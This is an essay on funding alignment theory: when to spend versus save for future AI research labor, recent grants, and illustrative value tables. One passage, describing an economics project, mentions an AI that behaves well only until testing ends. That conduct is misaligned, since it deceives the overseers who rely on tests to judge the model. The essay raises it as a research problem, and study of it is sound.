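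In the comments, Carol N traces part of the disagreement to a difference in goals. MacAskill thinks that even if humanity survives, the future could turn out far better or far worse, so money spent later to shape it may do more good than money spent now to prevent a catastrophe. A foundation that wants alignment methods before a deadline has less reason to save.

Theorists also take years to train. Someone who starts in January 2027 and needs two years to learn the field will have completed none of the 12 steps when AI labor arrives. An experienced theorist can start at once, but may take another job if funding stops, and the foundation can't count on hiring that person back in 2028. *we need unhobbled donors* argues more broadly that a dollar in 2026 can achieve things that a dollar in 2028 can't, citing elections and young people choosing careers. The career point applies to theory, though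 mainly to people who will still be useful once AI does most of the research.

### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a mathematical model of this choice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level abilities across most kinds of work. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year it spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. With their preferred numbers, the amount of research R changes at the rate

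x^0.3 × R^a − 0.03 × R

where x is yearly spending on research. The exponent 0.3 means that doubling the spending produces 23% more new research. The last term means that 3% of existing research loses its value each year. For comparison, they guessed that 1% to 30% of research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, which implies a loss of roughly 3% to 12% a year. The number a is positive if earlier research makes new research easier and negative if it makes it harder. They set it to zero because they were unsure.

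In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve that depends on research and influence together. The funder chooses a spending plan to maximize that chance, averaged over the dates when AGI might arrive. Cook and Corlouer started the funder with $4 billion that grew by 20% a year at first, with the growth rate falling to 8.5% over ten years. The model has about 40 parameters, and Cook says he sometimes spent no more than five minutes on one.

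They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their money a year, and up to 35% in some cases, compared with an actual rate of at most 3%. The high figures apply when AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. In a later version that allowed for uncertainty about nearly every number, the best constant rate was 4% to 6%. They also found that funders should spend faster if research is highly sequential, a result they didn't expect and left for later work.

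The model's assumptions about AI labor are very different from those behind the case for waiting. In the basic version, AI doesn't help with research, and the funder can't spend its savings once AGI is clearly close. Another version adds a period when it can, but doubling research spending during that period produces only 3.5% more research, because Cook and Corlouer expected only a few people inside AI companies to have the necessary access. They also assumed that doubling the research done beforehand makes this last-minute research 23% more productive. In this version, earlier human research and last-minute work are therefore complements by assumption. Adding the period led the funder to spend more beforehand.

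Later events have changed several of the model's inputs. Its starting capital was estimated from a total of $32.3 billion, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed less than three weeks after publication. Halving the starting capital lowers the model's measure of success from 0.32 to 0.22, and a poorer funder tends to save more at first. The large fortunes that people now hold in AI companies have the opposite effect, if their owners give as promised.

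Expected dates for AGI have also moved closer. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a median AGI date of 2027 with one of 2039. A funder that went from being nearly certain of the later date to nearly certain of the earlier one would gain about 40% by changing its plan. A funder that changed its view in the opposite direction would gain about 20%, and small changes in confidence hardly matter. Some forecasters now expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, so the high spending rates look more relevant than they did in 2022.

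The model assumes a single funder and no useful research outside that funder's control. Both assumptions have become less realistic. A foundation that controls only part of the money has to guess how others will respond, and AI companies can now run alignment research agents themselves. Cook and Corlouer expected the assumption about outside research to be the model's biggest weakness, and noted that if others do a great deal, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. A 2026 version of the model would need to include the companies' work, an uncertain date for good AI theorists, and a limit on how much money can speed up sequential research.

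## Which theory to fund now

In July 2026, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Coefficient is paying for theorists and AI labor together, starting now, although it could have kept the money to buy AI labor later.

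Resolution says $108 million of the grant is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. The money will pay for researchers, tokens (the units of text companies use to bill for AI models) and chips to run small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. Resolution will give a small part to other alignment researchers and to the field's shared infrastructure.

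Resolution gives two reasons for being ambitious now. First, AI systems have begun to make real progress on theory, where it believes false progress is easier to detect. Second, funding for AI safety is growing quickly, and Resolution expects much more to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who own Anthropic shares. If Resolution is right, funding is scarcer today than it will be in 2028, which favors spending now over saving. However, Resolution hopes to raise more money, so it has an interest in making this argument.

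For comparison, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, another AI safety group, in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient expects to give away about $2 billion across all its causes in 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made many smaller grants through a fund called the Alignment Project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, in fields from mathematics to cognitive science. The fund had £27 million, about £450,000 per project, so the whole round cost less than a quarter of the Resolution grant.

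OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. One reason it gives in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* is that some research should still matter if today's dominant methods stop working as models improve. The grant is therefore partly insurance, which can be worth buying even if OpenAI expects its own methods to succeed.

UK AISI also does some of the framing itself in *Our priority research areas*, which lists questions for people in different disciplines, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. But the fund is closed to new applications. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to run other academic grant programs.

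### Paying for people or for AI labor

Africa advises funders to pay for open-ended technical work and formalization, two of his four categories of alignment research, but not for specified execution. He reasons that funding the right mathematicians becomes much more valuable if AI lets them carry out more of their ideas.

He gave this advice in March 2026, and the part about open-ended technical work is less convincing now. AI's recent results in mathematics suggest that it may soon replace human work on new proofs as easily as human work on routine lemmas. The case for formalization is stronger, because there is still little evidence that AI can tell which definition captures a concern about alignment.

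Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who posed the vault problem, put more emphasis on buying AI labor. In October 2025, when she was a senior advisor at Coefficient, she told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that she wanted funders to keep testing whether AI could do their grantees' work and to be ready to spend heavily on AI once it could. She did not want them to put off all other work until then. Funders could also track what share of their grants pays for AI and check whether that share is rising as fast as AI's abilities.

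Cotra added that if AI became very good at mathematics, funders might shift their technical grants toward mathematical work, where their money would produce much more. AI has since become very good at mathematics, so her advice now also favors theory, though it implies spending a larger share of the money on tokens than Africa's advice does.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has already cancelled a funding competition because of AI progress, shortly before applications closed. It had planned to give a nonprofit £18 million to develop machine learning capabilities, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple explains that he came to expect frontier models to acquire many of these capabilities anyway.

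Dalrymple then expanded another part of the program, which builds open-source tools for proving mathematically that software and other systems behave correctly. He argues that these tools will become more valuable as AI gets better at using them. So ARIA treated the cancelled project as a substitute for AI progress and the tools as a complement to it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still includes long-term bets on theoretical foundations. The cancelled work was engineering, so the decision is weak evidence about alignment theory. But it shows that a funder can accept the redundancy argument for one project without accepting it for all.

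*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes buying AI labor on a large scale now. A team would start with about $5 million for a year, including $3 million for compute. If it could show, by an agreed measure, that more spending produced more safety, the funder would quickly add $14 million and then $108 million. This plan suits work such as monitoring AI systems, where a team can count the failures it catches. The author is much less sure how it would work for conceptual research, but still wants people to try.

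Theorists can't easily plot safety against spending, since ten definitions may be no better than one, but a funder could pay them in stages. It could release a second payment if AI agents make more progress with a theorist's definition than without it, or if other researchers try to break the definition and fail. The conditions on Resolution's $52 million concern hiring and compute instead. Those are easier to check, but Resolution could meet them without learning anything useful about alignment.

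Some critics object to alignment theory itself, whether humans or AIs do it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post, is skeptical of ARC's mathematical approach because almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and intuition. Making proofs easy to produce doesn't answer this objection, because AI could prove thousands of theorems that don't apply to real neural networks. However, that progress in deep learning came from systems whose work people could check.

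*Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that jobs and funding discourage ambitious safety research. A commenter named Buck replied that he was glad ARC had done its work, but that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers, had probably been bad for the field because the people working on it could have done something more useful. A critic of ambitious research can therefore still favor one theoretical agenda, and a funder has to compare each project with what the same people would otherwise do.

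### Three cases and three uses of $1 million

Suppose the foundation can spend $1 million on routine proofs or on framing problems, or hold it to buy AI labor at the end of 2028. Framing here includes writing definitions and developing the judgment to assess what AI researchers do with them. The numbers below are invented. One unit of value is what $1 million of human theory achieves if people do all the research.

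| Use of $1 million | AI theory labor arrives in time and needs no human groundwork (30%) | It arrives but needs framed problems and judges (50%) | It doesn't arrive in time or people can't rely on it (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine proofs | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Framing | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Money held for AI labor | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 |

The expected value of framing is 30% of 0.1 plus 50% of 2 plus 20% of 1, or 1.23. Most of this comes from the middle case, in which AI researchers can do much more with a well-framed problem than people could alone.

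Framing is at least as good as routine proofs in every column, so routine proofs can't beat it, whatever the probabilities. The choice between framing and saving does depend on the probabilities. Saving is better by 1.4 units if AI needs no groundwork. Framing is better by 1.5 units if AI needs groundwork and by 1 unit if useful AI labor never arrives.

If the chance that AI labor fails to arrive stays at 20%, saving is better than framing when the chance that AI needs no groundwork is above about 48%. This threshold changes only a little under other assumptions about failure. It would be about 52% if AI labor were certain to arrive in time, and 42% if AI were certain to need no groundwork whenever it did arrive. So people who accept the values in the table disagree about the grant mainly when they put the chance that AI needs no groundwork on opposite sides of about 50%.

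They may also reject the values, especially the 2 for framing. If framing is worth less than about 0.94 in that case, saving is better even at the original probabilities. Two experiments give conflicting hints about this number, though neither tested theory. Anthropic's agents did no better when they started from human ideas about measurable failures, which suggests a low value. Meta's agent built much harder benchmarks with detailed human direction, which suggests a higher one.

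The zero assigned to saved money may be too low, because the foundation could still spend it on human theorists if AI proved unreliable while there was still time. Raising the zero to 0.5 would increase the expected value of saving from 0.70 to 0.80, still well below that of framing.

On the other hand, the savings might shrink if AI disappoints. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Austin Chen, 2026) includes the question of how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited Claude's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher, if anything. Cotra suggests that funders hold shares in companies such as Nvidia, so that their savings grow if AI labor becomes expensive. But those shares would probably fall in a crash, just when the foundation might want to pay people for research instead of AI.

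### Why a mix can be better

Splitting the money between framing and saving makes sense because the best theorists and problems are limited, so the second million for framing usually achieves less than the first. Uncertainty alone would not justify a split. If every $1 million for framing had an expected value of 1.23 and every $1 million saved had an expected value of 0.70, a foundation maximizing expected value would put everything into framing.

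Suppose the foundation has $10 million, and each additional million spent on framing is worth 10% less than the one before. Each million saved is worth the same, because the foundation would be a small buyer of AI labor. The next table shows the best split between framing and saving for different chances that AI needs no groundwork, assuming a 20% chance that AI labor fails to arrive.

| Chance that AI needs no groundwork | Value of first $1 million for framing | Value of each $1 million saved | Best split of $10 million |
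|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.42 | 0.60 | $9 million framing, $1 million saved |
| 30% | 1.23 | 0.70 | $6 million framing, $4 million saved |
| 40% | 1.04 | 0.80 | $3 million framing, $7 million saved |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.90 | All saved |

A change of ten percentage points moves about $3 million from one use to the other, but a split close to the best one loses little value. At 30%, the best split is worth 8.6 units, compared with 8.0 for spending everything on framing and 7.0 for saving everything. The foundation could also start with the split that is best at 30% and revise it every six months based on new evidence about how well AI can frame problems.

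If other funders have already funded the first $6 million of good framing work, the foundation's first million is effectively the seventh, worth about 0.65 at the 30% estimate, and saving would be slightly better. Resolution's grant makes it more likely that this work is already funded in the areas where Resolution hires.

Resolution leaves other areas open. It worries that recruiting experienced theorists will reduce opportunities for younger ones, and it would like the field to create something like postdoctoral positions for young researchers with their own agendas. Funding a young researcher who can already frame a good problem may be a better use of the foundation's money than funding a senior theorist whom Resolution would hire anyway.

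Returns could also rise before they fall. Resolution expects researchers in neighboring areas to solve one another's problems if they talk often. For example, work on explaining neural networks has produced conjectures that specialists in computational complexity might settle. If Resolution is right, a few concentrated grants could achieve more than the same money spread over 60 projects. But a mistaken assumption shared by everyone in one large organization would be harder to notice.

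### Questions to ask of a proposal

A proposal rarely fits neatly into one row of the table. A single project may involve a new definition, several routine proofs and a graduate student who is learning the field. Four questions help separate the parts worth funding now:

- Could an AI recreate the output cheaply by the time anyone needs it?
- Would an AI researcher's work change because of it?
- Does it train people who can judge results?
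- Does it pay off if useful AI labor never comes?

The foundation can partly test whether AI could recreate the output. Before it pays a theorist $300,000, it could spend $1,000 running the best available model on the same problem. It should give the model the original vague concern rather than the precise question in the proposal, because finding that question may be the valuable part of the theorist's work. If the model succeeds, the grant is probably unnecessary. If it fails, that is much weaker evidence that the grant is needed, since models may be far better by 2028.

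To find out whether AI researchers would work differently, the foundation can ask the applicant to name a decision that the result would change. "They would stop trying this class of training methods" might be a good answer, but "they would understand agency better" is too vague to check. ARC's conjecture about circuits passes this test because ARC has said that a disproof might make it change direction.

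Training judges is worth more when the work gives people clear evidence of their mistakes. A grant could require a theorist to predict which of several AI-written arguments will hold up when other experts try to refute them, and to compare the predictions with the results. Over two years, this would show whether the theorist's judgment was improving.

A project that is useful without AI labor protects the foundation if the foundation's forecast is wrong, which is close to OpenAI's reason for supporting independent research. But at a 20% chance of failure, this protection accounts for only 0.2 of framing's 1.23 units in the table. A project that is useful only without AI labor should therefore have a lower priority than one that AI researchers can also use.

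### Two projects from the Alignment Project

Two of the projects that UK AISI describes show how the answers can differ. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues apply mechanism design and information design to AI. Mechanism design studies how rules shape the behavior of people with their own aims, and information design concerns what each participant gets to know. They are studying how an AI's behavior adapts to users' preferences over time, and what developers could achieve by controlling what it remembers. For example, an AI with no memory of earlier tests might find it harder to behave well only until the testing ends.

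Once the economists have written down a precise model, AI could probably find the best rules within it with very little effort. AI would have a harder time replacing them in choosing what the model should assume about an AI's aims and knowledge. A good framework could lead AI researchers to treat memory as something to design instead of a fixed feature of the system. But it could also mislead them if trained models don't behave like the agents in economic theory. The foundation should therefore ask the team which observation of a real AI model would show that the framework's assumptions are wrong.

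The project also introduces experienced economists to alignment, who may later be able to judge AI-written arguments about incentives. That benefit will be small if they return to other work when the grant ends. Even without AI labor, the framework could help developers and policymakers set rules for AI systems, although somebody would have to turn it into practical advice.

The other project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is about optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimizers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein helped develop an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, designed so that its behavior follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it at a meaningful scale and check whether changing part of the model speeds up training and improves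 performance. They will also study whether the optimizer's predictability helps people steer training toward aligned solutions.

AI agents should soon be able to run most of the tests of speed and performance, because the method already exists and the results have clear scores. Steering is harder. In the vault problem, a predictable optimizer might let researchers estimate how likely training is to produce the honest reporter, but only if someone can describe the difference between the two reporters in terms the optimizer's mathematics can use. A precise description would change what AI researchers look for, whereas another speed measurement probably wouldn't.

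This project has the clearer payoff if AI research labor never becomes available, since developers could adopt a better optimizer directly. It would also train people to connect theories of learning with real training runs. A funder who thinks AI will probably need human groundwork could support both projects. Most of the economists' grant would pay for their time. The Stanford grant would pay Silverstein and Ganguli to work out how to describe an aligned solution in terms an optimizer can use, and would buy AI labor for as many of the test runs as possible.
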